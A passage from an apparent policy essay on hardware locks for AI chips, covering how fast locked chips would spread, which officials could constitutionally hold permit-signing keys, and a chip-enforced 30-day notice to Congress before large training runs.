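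Chips without locks would also remain in use. If computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, and this year's sales count as 1, all sales so far add up to about 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1.67. If every chip sold from next year had a lock, their share after one year would be:

2.5 ÷ (1.67 + 2.5) = 60 per cent

After two years it would be about 84 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent would still include far more chips than a frontier run needs, so a law would also have to require records of where the large clusters of older chips are.

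Congress cannot hold one of the keys, but it can choose from several other possible signatories.

| Possible signatory | Could it lawfully hold a key? |
|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, for its own runs |
| Members of the licensing commission | Yes, if the president appoints them and the law sets the standard |
| An independent evaluator | Probably, if the commission can overrule it |
| A state governor | Probably, since states can already block some federal licences under the Clean Water Act |
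| A federal judge | Uncertain, because judges decide legal disputes and do not normally license companies |
| The Comptroller General | No, because Congress can remove this official |
| A committee, its members or staff | No |

A governor is the most interesting choice for anyone worried about a president, because a president cannot dismiss a governor. But a governor whose state wants data centres may sign everything, and one with presidential ambitions may refuse for publicity. Another protection would be to give each of the five commissioners a separate key and require four to sign. If a president then dismissed two of them, approval would be impossible until the Senate confirmed a replacement or the law allowed a temporary one.

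Congress could still use the lock to enforce advance notice of large training runs without holding a key. The law could require the system to send the joint committee a record of every permit, and require chips to reject any permit for a large run until 30 days after the committee received that record. Every large run would wait the same time, so no legislator would choose which ones to delay. An official who wanted to skip the notice would have to defeat the lock as well as break the law.
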